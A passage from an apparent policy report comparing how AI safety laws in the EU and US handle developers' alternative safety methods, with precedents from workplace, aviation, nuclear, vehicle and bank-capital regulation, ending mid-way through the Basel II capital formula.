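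The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission can also fine a provider, up to the same limit, for refusing to supply information or access. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

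The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026), whose firm represents GPAI providers, infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If that reading is right, officials are judging all providers against the code, which goes further than the wording of Article 55(2).

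In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen explained that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether non-signatories are getting more requests than signatories, as the guidelines predicted they would.

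Much of the supervision happens in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a first tool, with formal powers available if these are not enough. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit can check several signatories against one code more easily than it can judge a different safety program from each developer.

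A provider that relies on an alternative could release several more generations of models before it knows whether it is safe from a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules published in October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

By early December 2026, no assessment of a provider's alternative means had become public, nor had any decision on a developer's use of the "similarly safe or safer" test. The Commission may have accepted or rejected alternatives in its private dialogues, but other developers cannot learn from those decisions, which makes the wider adoption of better methods anticipated in Recital (f) hard to achieve. OSHA publishes the variances it grants, with its reasons, so other employers know what kind of proof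 has worked.

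## Which US AI laws and bills excuse developers who meet another standard?

None of the three state frontier AI laws lets a developer replace a safety rule with its own method by proving that the method is equally safe. Early drafts of a 2024 California bill came fairly close to allowing this. The state laws do let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, mostly for reporting incidents, and several bills would excuse developers on easier terms than proving equal safety.

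### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others of similar ability. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a detailed safety protocol and follow official guidance. Before releasing the model, the developer had to add safeguards against misuse. The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), let developers avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption", which the February version called a "positive safety determination".

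A model qualified if its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later changes by other people, such as fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. This test was much harder to meet than the one for workplace variances, which requires showing only that an alternative is more likely than not to be at least as safe as following the rule.

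A developer could claim the exemption before training, based on a prediction, or afterwards, based on test results. It could also qualify by comparison if its model performed worse than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and had no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or another exempt model. A company training the most capable model yet could not qualify by comparison. Because each newly exempt model had to score below its reference, a series of exemptions could not gradually admit more capable models, as it might under the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test.

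The developer would have decided for itself whether it qualified, then sent a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certificate under penalty of perjury giving its reasons. The office would not have had to approve the claim, but the developer could not have relied on an unreasonable one. A claim was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a weakness in its testing that a rival with a comparable model, or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had identified before the release. The standard would therefore have become stricter as developers and such bodies found more weaknesses.

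The exemption excused developers of harmless models, who could have dropped the precautions without replacing them. It did not cover alternative methods, so a developer with a dangerous model could not have used it, even with a better security system than the guidance described.

Open-source developers and start-up investors objected that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model before training it, especially if strangers could modify it afterwards. They also feared that a wrong prediction could lead to prison, but this fear was exaggerated because perjury requires a knowing falsehood. The bill also treated an honest error as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the full duties. The objection about prediction was sounder, but from April the exemption was optional, so a developer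 that couldn't rule out dangerous abilities only had to follow the ordinary rules.

Amendments to California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 deleted the exemption and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The threshold excluded smaller developers without requiring them to prove anything. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that deleting the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. A company that spent heavily but remained well behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before it started training.

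The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. The deleted exemption would have addressed part of that objection, since it excused large models that could not do great harm.

### State laws that accept a federal rule

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but on different terms.

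| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| What the federal rule must contain | Equivalent or stricter reporting | Equivalent or stricter reporting | The same, plus equivalent protection against catastrophic risk and equivalent or stricter audits |
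| Reports to the state | Not required | Copies at the same time | Not required |

The California clause, in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), applies only to the section on incidents, so a developer that uses it must still publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must declare that it intends to rely on the federal rule. That rule can be a guidance document, so a developer could make voluntary federal advice binding on itself by opting in. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, even if the contract is less protective.

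The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has nearly the same wording, but the state still gets copies of the reports. The states' reporting deadlines differ, so a federal rule could satisfy one state and not another. For example, a ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's but much looser than New York's.

Illinois sets stricter conditions for its exemption, but the exemption is broader. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the federal rule must match the state's on incident reporting, handling of catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer that follows such a rule complies with the entire Act. The state's emergency management agency "shall" designate one or more such rules, whereas officials in California and New York "may" do so. The drafters did not explain what the agency should do if no federal rule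 qualifies.

None of the three clauses gives a developer relief for having an unusually good way of detecting incidents, and a developer that opts in does not have to show anything about its own safety.

### Why there is little to be exempted from

New York adopted a different kind of duty but did not keep it. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model in some dangerous circumstances, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* describes the test as "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, praised the New York bill because such a duty would give the state recourse against companies that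 fail to protect the public.

The legislature then replaced the act's main article. The new version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and no longer lists releasing a model that is too risky as a violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

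An equivalence exemption would have been odd even for the original ban, which required developers to avoid an unreasonable risk but already let them choose how.

The publish-and-follow laws give developers even more freedom. Suppose a developer's framework promises six weeks of testing before each release, and the developer concludes that a new automated method can do the same work in two. Under a prescriptive rule, it would have to prove this to get an exemption. Under SB 53, it revises its framework and publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The justification does not have to show that two weeks of testing are as safe as six, and no official has to accept it. The developer breaks the law only if it cuts the testing before revising the framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million.

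A developer can therefore change its safety measures more easily than an employer with a workplace variance can, and it can weaken them. Market pressure, public criticism, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may discourage this, but the California and New York duties to publish a framework set no minimum standard for the measures.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such mandate in a US state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section, and describe any material deviation and the reason for it. This independent record resembles the start of an equivalence procedure, but the Act doesn't excuse a deviation even if it is well reasoned. It also doesn't require the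 auditor to assess whether the framework itself is good enough.

The fixed requirements in these laws, such as reporting deadlines, the contents of transparency reports and the disclosure statements that large developers must file in New York and Illinois, nearly all concern disclosure. Exemptions from them would reduce paperwork but would not give developers more freedom to use better safety techniques, because the laws do not prescribe which techniques to use.

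### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. The requirements would have to cover every topic a framework has to address, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the decision to release a model. They would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

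The minimum requirements could be as general as the state laws' lists of topics. If they were specific, such as a fixed period of testing before release, the United States would have a baseline rule for frontier AI safety. The bill's sections on rulemaking and developers' duties include no procedure for a developer to depart from a minimum requirement by showing that an alternative works as well. A developer with a better method would have to persuade the Under Secretary to change the rule for everyone, possibly at the next annual review.

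A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

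This is a cost-benefit test, and it can give a different answer from an equivalence test. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a model has expected benefits of $50 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the developer then drops a precaution and the chance rises to 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion, which is still less than the benefits, so the model passes again. The change would fail an equivalence test with a margin of zero because it triples the risk.

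The permitted risk also grows with the value of the model. At $200 billion in benefits, the same arithmetic would allow a chance of catastrophe just under 20%. Supporters could reply that refusing a very useful model sacrifices its benefits, which an equivalence test ignores. That is a fair argument about whether to release a model at all, but a poor reason to let a developer skip an inexpensive precaution on a model it will release anyway. The definition alone would not prevent that, though the Under Secretary's minimum requirements might, as might an IVO that insisted on corrective action.

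The bill gives flexibility to the IVOs. Each license applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Two IVOs could therefore use different methods to enforce the same test. The Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO whose approved models fail the test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

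The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the statutes the bill targets. If Congress enacted the bill in that form, the state clauses that recognize an equivalent federal rule would have little effect.

### Waivers and liability shields

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations that hinder their products. A company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them, but it would not have to show that the public would be as safe as under the regulation. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. Because the bill concerns federal regulations, it would help a company selling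 an AI medical product more than a developer whose safety duties come from state law. If the Under Secretary wrote fixed safety requirements under the FRONTIER Act, a broad waiver power could cover those too unless Congress excluded them.

Other bills offer developers protection from lawsuits rather than exemptions from rules. Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, a developer could defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a private body designated by the state had certified its model. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire the same kind of private assessor, but its summary includes no liability protection in return.

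SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would require much less. As introduced in February 2026, it would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model. The protocol must explain "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors, so a developer that used none could say so and still qualify.

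Read literally, the liability shield would apply only to the largest disasters, so a developer could be liable for a chemical attack that injured 60 people but not for one that injured 600.

The bill also includes several alternatives to its own conditions. A developer could skip the protocol and the report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test is based on much the same idea, but adds benchmarks, a safety margin and conditions on the earlier model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would also count.

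Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Both companies supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. They agreed on publishing frameworks and submitting to audits, but not on whether publishing a framework should protect a developer after a catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill to its AI and Social Media panel in February, and it had gone no further by April. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July.

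The table sorts these measures by the kind of relief they offer.

| Measure | Kind of relief | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's limited duty exemption | Firm-specific, but for proving a model harmless and not for proving an alternative equivalent | Deleted in 2024, before the veto |
| SB 53 | Equivalence between governments' rules | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Equivalence between governments' rules | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
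| SB 315 | Equivalence between governments' rules | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | No procedure for departing from its minimum requirements | Draft dated July 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | Waiver | Introduced September 2025 |
| SB 813 | Liability safe harbor, through outside certification | Introduced 2025 |
| SB 3444 | Liability safe harbor, through publishing and following a protocol | In a Senate panel as of April 2026 |

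## What happened where regulators judged each alternative case by case?

US regulators have long judged alternatives to their safety rules one at a time, for workplaces, aircraft, nuclear plants and, more recently, driverless vehicles. Some of the alternatives they approved were clearly better than the rule. But the reviews were slow even when the question was easy. The nuclear regulator, which let plants replace a whole safety program, badly underestimated the work involved.

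### Workplaces: about one approval a year

OSHA receives about 12 variance applications a year, more than 83% of them for permanent variances under section 6(d). In *Occupational Safety and Health Act Variance Regulations* (2025), a cost estimate for the White House budget office, OSHA assumes that it will deny 11 and grant one. Each application takes about 80 hours of technical review and 19 of administration. A denial letter adds 10 hours. A grant adds about 400, because officials must draft separate public notices of the application and the decision. The program uses 1,708 staff hours a year, less than one full-time job, and costs the government $95,924.

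OSHA estimates that each application takes the employer 30 hours of a human resources assistant's time, or about $1,000. That estimate includes devising the alternative, so it must be too low for a serious engineering proposal.

Many of the applications that fail are weak. Those that OSHA turned down between 1995 and 2017 include three that proposed something cheaper but not equally safe. A transport company wanted to excuse forklift drivers from wearing seat belts, a consulting firm wanted to put up steel columns with two anchor bolts instead of four, and a tank company offered training in place of fall protection.

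The totals still overstate how often OSHA rejected a good idea. An association of diving contractors applied on behalf of 41 member companies that wanted to follow the rules for recreational diving instructors, which would have let them work without a decompression chamber at the dive site. Those companies account for dozens of rows in OSHA's table, all marked as withdrawn because the application was incomplete. Other employers withdrew because they did not need a variance, or because their state ran its own safety program and OSHA had no authority to decide.

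Employers' lawyers took the same record as proof that variances are nearly impossible to get. Workforce Bulletin's *OSHA Publishes New Information on Its Variance Procedures*, a law-firm post from about 2012, reports that 202 applications were denied or withdrawn from 1995 to 2010, and that OSHA had granted fewer than 30 permanent variances in its history. The post also gives fewer than 30 as the number then in effect. This may be a mix-up, because variances for construction projects end with the project, so the two totals should differ. OSHA's *Variances in Effect & Interim Orders* listed 13 permanent variances and two interim orders in March 2026. The oldest, from 1976, lets a galvanizing plant in Atlanta rely on a tank's high sides and wide ledges instead of a guardrail.

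OSHA also makes it risky to submit a bad application. Under its *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024), when officials reject an application as defective, they ask the local office to inspect the work described in the application within 30 days, unless OSHA had already cited the employer. After a full review, they can deny an application "with prejudice", which stops the employer from applying again.

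### A tunnel on Long Island

A successful application by Ballard Marine Construction shows what good evidence looks like. The company was a contractor on a sewage tunnel project in Nassau County, New York, which used a boring machine in soft ground below the water table. Compressed air in the machine's front chamber keeps the ground from collapsing. Up to three workers occasionally enter the chamber to inspect the cutting head or change its tools, at pressures of up to 29 pounds per square inch above normal. Nitrogen dissolves in their tissues while they work. If the pressure then drops too fast, the nitrogen forms bubbles in the blood and causes decompression illness, or "the bends".

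OSHA's standard requires automatic controls that lower the pressure continuously during decompression, following the agency's own tables. It also requires a special chamber if decompression takes more than 75 minutes. Ballard proposed using the French labor ministry's 1992 tables, under which the pressure drops in stages and workers breathe oxygen for part of the time. A trained attendant would control the pressure by hand while a supervisor and a specialist physician oversaw the process, and the crew would decompress in the machine's own airlocks.

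Researchers had already measured how often workers got decompression illness, which the standard exists to prevent. The Federal Register's *Ballard Marine Construction Bay Park Conveyance Tunnel Project; Grant of Permanent Variance* (2024) cites a 1997 article reporting 60 cases in 4,168 exposures under OSHA's decompression tables, a rate of 1.44%. A Danish tunnel project that used the French tables had six cases in 7,220 decompressions, or 0.08%.

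The two projects differed in pressure and probably in medical care, so the tables may not explain the whole gap. The Danish project had a rate of 0.14% before it switched to the French tables. At that rate, 7,220 decompressions would have produced about ten cases, so a fall to six could easily be luck. But the rate under OSHA's tables would have produced about 104. Ballard only had to match OSHA's tables, and the evidence for that was strong.

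The baseline rule had been doubtful from the start. OSHA derived its tables from Washington State's. According to the 1997 article, the expert who calculated the Washington tables had recommended lowering the pressure in stages, but the contractors and the union insisted on a continuous drop.

Ballard applied in March 2022. OSHA published the application and granted an interim order in August 2023, received no objections, and granted the variance in February 2024, more than 22 months after Ballard applied. By then it had approved six nearly identical variances and reviewed the science. OSHA's *McNally Tunneling Corp./ASI Marine Southerly Tunnel and Consolidation Project* (2025) describes a similar request for a tunnel in Cleveland. That request took 17 months and also met no objections, though the project needed more latitude because its workers would face 58 pounds per square inch, above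 the standard's limit of 50.

OSHA estimates that granting a variance takes about 500 hours of work, or roughly three months for one person. The rest of those 17 to 22 months must have been mostly waiting for applicants' answers, for comments, or for the several OSHA offices and lawyers who clear each notice. Interim orders did not help much, because OSHA grants one only after it finds that the alternative protects workers at least as well as the standard. The Cleveland contractors waited a year for an interim order.

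A regulator that repeatedly approves the same alternative should amend the rule. Ballard's variance ends with the project, so the company had to get another for its next tunnel, in Ohio. By the end of 2025 OSHA had granted at least ten variances from the same few provisions without amending them. Workforce Bulletin complained that chimney builders likewise kept needing permission for a type of hoist that OSHA had accepted many times.

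OSHA reported that it knew of no injuries from work under the earlier tunnel variances. The variances require employers to notify OSHA of pressure-related illnesses, so the absence of reports is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the number of decompressions. At the 1.44% rate, a project with 300 decompressions would have about four illnesses on average, so having none would be fairly good evidence that the alternative is no worse than OSHA's tables. A project with 30 would probably have no illnesses under either method.

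### Aircraft: a parachute instead of spin recovery

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft against detailed airworthiness rules. Section 21.21(b)(1) of its regulations lets it certify a design that breaks one of those rules if compensating factors "provide an equivalent level of safety". Engineers call this decision an ELOS finding.

FAA engineers consider a proposed alternative while they are already examining the aircraft, so the manufacturer does not have to explain the whole product to new officials. The engineers open an "issue paper", which sets out the problem, the agency's position, the manufacturer's position and eventually a conclusion. An FAA (2010) order standardized this procedure, and FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) replaced that order. The FAA can accept an alternative without first asking for public comment,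 and it records its reasons in a memorandum. The memoranda cover only accepted proposals, so they do not show how many the engineers rejected.

One example is the Cirrus SR20, a four-seat airplane. The rules at the time required a small single-engine airplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one additional turn after the pilot applied the recovery controls. Cirrus designed a wing whose outer section keeps producing lift after the inner section has stalled, which makes the airplane harder to spin. It also fitted a parachute that lowers the entire airplane to the ground. The argument for equivalence was that many fatal spins begin too close to the ground for any pilot to recover, so preventing spins would save more lives than making them recoverable. The FAA accepted this argument in the summer of 1998 and certified the airplane that October.

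The FAA could approve the Cirrus without finding that it recovers from spins as well as other airplanes do, because it accepted strengths in other respects as compensation. This is a broader idea of equivalence than the one OSHA used when it compared illness rates, and it is harder to verify. The parachute has saved many people, but the number of rescues cannot show whether the airplane is equally safe without an estimate of how many of those pilots would have recovered in a conventional airplane. Cirrus's early safety record disappointed many pilots, and it improved after the company and its owners' association trained people to use the parachute sooner. The parachute's benefit depended on how people behaved, which engineers could not fully test before certification.

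Findings inside a certification project can still take a long time. In 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes drew attention to how much certification work the FAA delegates to manufacturers, Congress passed a law on aircraft certification that also dealt with delay. One section requires a process for resolving certification issues, with milestones that the agency and the applicant agree on and a right of appeal. The FAA's *Order 8100.20* implements that section.

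### Nuclear plants: replacing a whole program

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with fixed rules. For example, if the cables for a reactor's main and backup shutdown systems run through the same area, the plant must separate them with a three-hour fire barrier or use another listed arrangement, such as 20 feet of clear space with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

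Since 2004, section 50.48(c) of the NRC's regulations has let a plant replace this program with one based on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. The plant models how fires could start, spread and disable equipment, and estimates how likely each fire is to damage the reactor core. It can then concentrate its protection where the risk is highest. To switch, the plant needs the NRC to amend its operating license.

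The new program can be slightly less safe than the old one, but the plant has to show that any increase in risk is small and that adequate safety margins and several layers of protection remain. The NRC's general guidance on such changes, Regulatory Guide 1.174, treats an increase in the chance of core damage of less than one in a million per reactor per year as very small. It allows the agency to consider increases of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total chance of core damage is below one in 10,000.

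The equivalence margin here is therefore a number greater than zero. If 49 reactors each used the full one-in-a-million allowance, the chance of core damage somewhere among them would rise by about one in 20,000 per year. The margin may also look more precise than the evidence supports, because it applies to the output of a model of rare fires.

The NRC expected 49 reactors to switch, or 47% of the country's 104 operating reactors, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2011. Four reactors at two pilot plants, Shearon Harris and Oconee, had already switched. Two other sites had begun the work and then decided to keep their existing programs.

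The pilots took a long time. Shearon Harris, which has one reactor, applied in 2008 and received approval in 2010. By early 2011 the NRC's staff admitted that they had underestimated the complexity of the applications and the resources needed to review them. One commissioner explained in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) that, with existing resources, the staff could not have finished reviewing the applications due in 2011 and 2012 until the end of 2019. The staff asked for more reviewers and a staggered schedule, aiming to finish each initial review within two years and all of them by fiscal year 2016. Two commissioners hoped that later reviews would take about one year. Most other licensing work moved faster. At the end of fiscal year 2011, about 90% of the licensing requests in the NRC's inventory were no more than a year old.

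The commissioners approved the plan but would not divert unlimited resources to it. A week after the staff sent it to them, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the NRC needed its engineers for the response. Commissioner William Magwood also objected to the staff's proposal to take resources from work on fire-risk modeling methods, a database of fires, and experiments on how burning cables short-circuit. The reviews relied on this kind of knowledge, so diverting those resources to speed them up would have slowed research that could improve them.

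Meanwhile the NRC had promised not to penalize certain fire-protection violations while a plant prepared to switch. This period had already grown from two years to three (NRC, *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues*, 2011). The commissioners directed the staff to propose a further extension to match the new application dates (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2011). Chairman Gregory Jaczko opposed an extension at that point, arguing that blanket leniency removed the agency's means of pushing applicants forward. A longer queue let plants operate longer without full enforcement of either the old program or the new one.

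The commissioners also disagreed about whether switching made plants safer. Jaczko cited Shearon Harris and Oconee as proof that it did. Magwood wrote that the reviews involved "no issues of safety", since the old rules already protected the public adequately and the new program mostly saved plants from having to change equipment or procedures to comply. They may have had different baselines in mind. A new program can make a plant safer than it was with its accumulated violations, but no safer than it would have been if it had followed every old rule. Officials judging an AI developer's alternative would face the same choice of baseline if other developers did not fully comply with the standard rule.

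### Driverless trucks and cars

When a commercial truck stops on a highway, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, as far as 200 feet behind it on a divided road. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do this. In January 2023 Waymo and Aurora, which were developing such trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. By statute, the agency can grant an exemption for up to five years if the exemption would "likely achieve" at least the level of safety the rule provides.

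The companies supplied research on how passing motorists responded to the beacons. The agency refused the request in December 2024. It did not think the evidence established equivalence, and it objected to an exemption broad enough to cover any company operating driverless trucks. The decision took nearly two years, although the statute sets a deadline of 180 days.

In January 2025 Aurora asked a federal appeals court to review the refusal. That October the agency, by then under a new administration, gave Aurora a three-month waiver to use the beacons. Waivers have almost the same legal safety test as exemptions, but they are meant for short, narrow relief and do not require public comment beforehand. The time limit answered part of the objection about breadth, but it did not supply a measurement of how much safety the triangles provide, which an alternative would have to match.

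Carmakers apply to a different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and can qualify under one of several tests. Federal vehicle standards assume a human driver who needs things like mirrors and a windshield. Under the statute behind Part 555 of the agency's regulations, a manufacturer can get a temporary exemption by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. If the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, it only has to show that the exemption would not "unreasonably" lower safety. As of 2025, the statute limited exemptions on either ground to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer and two years at a time, with renewals.

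Nuro, which made small electric delivery vehicles that carry no people, applied for an exemption on the low-emission ground in October 2018. In February 2020, NHTSA gave it the first such exemption for an automated vehicle, covering up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Nuro had an easy case because mirrors and a windshield do little for a vehicle with no driver or passengers.

Exemptions for vehicles that carry people proved harder to get. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise applied in February 2022 for the Origin, a passenger vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. General Motors shelved the vehicle in July 2024, after 29 months without a decision. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, did not apply at first. It declared in 2022 that its vehicle, which also has no steering wheel, met the existing standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. In August 2025 the agency closed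 the investigation and exempted the vehicles for research and demonstration, under a separate power that does not require proof of equal safety. Zoox still needed a Part 555 exemption to run a commercial service. In June 2025 NHTSA had promised to start deciding Part 555 applications in months instead of years.

### Why some reviews were quicker than others

| Request | What the applicant had to show | Time to a decision |
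|---|---|---|
| Ballard's tunnel | Conditions as safe as the standard's, more likely than not | 22 months, approved |
| Cleveland tunnel | The same | 17 months, approved |
| Shearon Harris fire program | At most a small increase in risk, with margins and layers of protection kept | About two years, approved |
| Waymo's and Aurora's beacons | Likely equal or greater safety | 23 months, refused |
| Nuro's delivery vehicle | No unreasonable reduction in safety | 16 months, approved |
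| Cruise's Origin | Depends on the ground chosen | None after 29 months |

Technical difficulty does not explain these times very well. Replacing a nuclear plant's whole fire program took about as long as approving a decompression method that OSHA had approved six times before. The NRC's delay came from work that needed scarce experts, while most of OSHA's came from procedure. Hiring more engineers would help the NRC but do little for OSHA, which needs fewer clearances or a rule change that makes repeat applications unnecessary. The 180-day limit for truck exemptions shows that a deadline alone may not work either.

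Precedent should make reviews cheaper. The NRC sometimes waives its fees for early applicants because what it learns from them improves its guidance for everyone else. OSHA wasted that advantage in its tunnel cases. At OSHA's pace, a frontier developer would gain little from an approval unless it covered a method used across several models, such as one for securing weights.

Applicants did best when their alternative changed one thing and someone had already measured the harm it might cause. Ballard could cite thousands of decompressions, and Nuro could show that the parts its vehicle lacked would have protected nobody. Aurora had to predict how motorists would react to an unfamiliar signal, and it had no established figure for the old signal to compare against. Most catastrophic AI risks are more like the reactor fires, which are too rare for their frequency to be measured by counting them.

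The word "equivalent" also gave officials more discretion than it appears to. OSHA wanted alternatives that were as safe "on the whole", and also checked each one separately. The FAA let strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. The NRC accepted a small, stated increase in risk, and NHTSA could accept any reduction in safety that was not unreasonable. The truck agency refused the beacons, then allowed them for one company within ten months under nearly the same wording. A legislature that wants consistent decisions would have to specify whether gains against one danger can offset losses against another, how large a loss it will accept, and whether to compare an alternative with the rule as written or as firms actually follow it.

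## What happened when banks could replace a fixed rule with their own risk models?

Bank regulators gave firms more freedom than the officials who reviewed tunnels and fire programs did. The regulators approved a bank's method for estimating risk, and the bank's estimates then determined how much capital it had to hold against each loan. German data show that banks used this freedom to hold far less capital than the regulators had intended.

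The protection here is capital, the money that a bank's shareholders have invested or left in the business. A bank lends this money along with a much larger amount borrowed mostly from depositors. Suppose it lends €100, of which €8 is capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the shareholders lose €5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10, the capital is gone and someone else, often a government insurance fund, must cover the other €2. Shareholders prefer to put in less because they then earn more profit per euro invested and don't bear the whole cost of a failure. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

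The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. It gave each type of asset a fixed "risk weight" between 0% and 100%, and required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a €1 million loan needed €80,000 of capital whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling restaurant chain. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

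Basel II, the Committee's 2004 revision, let a bank either keep a version of the fixed weights or apply to use an "internal ratings-based" approach, in which its own estimate of each borrower's chance of default determined the weight. In Germany, a bank had to show supervisors that it had used its models for at least three years and that they measured risk well. It then had to check them against actual defaults every year.

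This resembles a demonstrated-equivalence exemption, with the fixed weights as the baseline rule, except that the bank had to show that its estimates were accurate, not that depositors would be as safe as under the fixed weights. The regulators had already set the formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, which compensated them for the cost of building the models.

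### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The Basel II formula for a loan to a company is

*K* = *LGD* × [N((G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*] × *A*

*K* is the required capital as a share of the loan. *PD* is the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and *LGD* ("loss given default") is the share of the loan the bank would then lose. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse.

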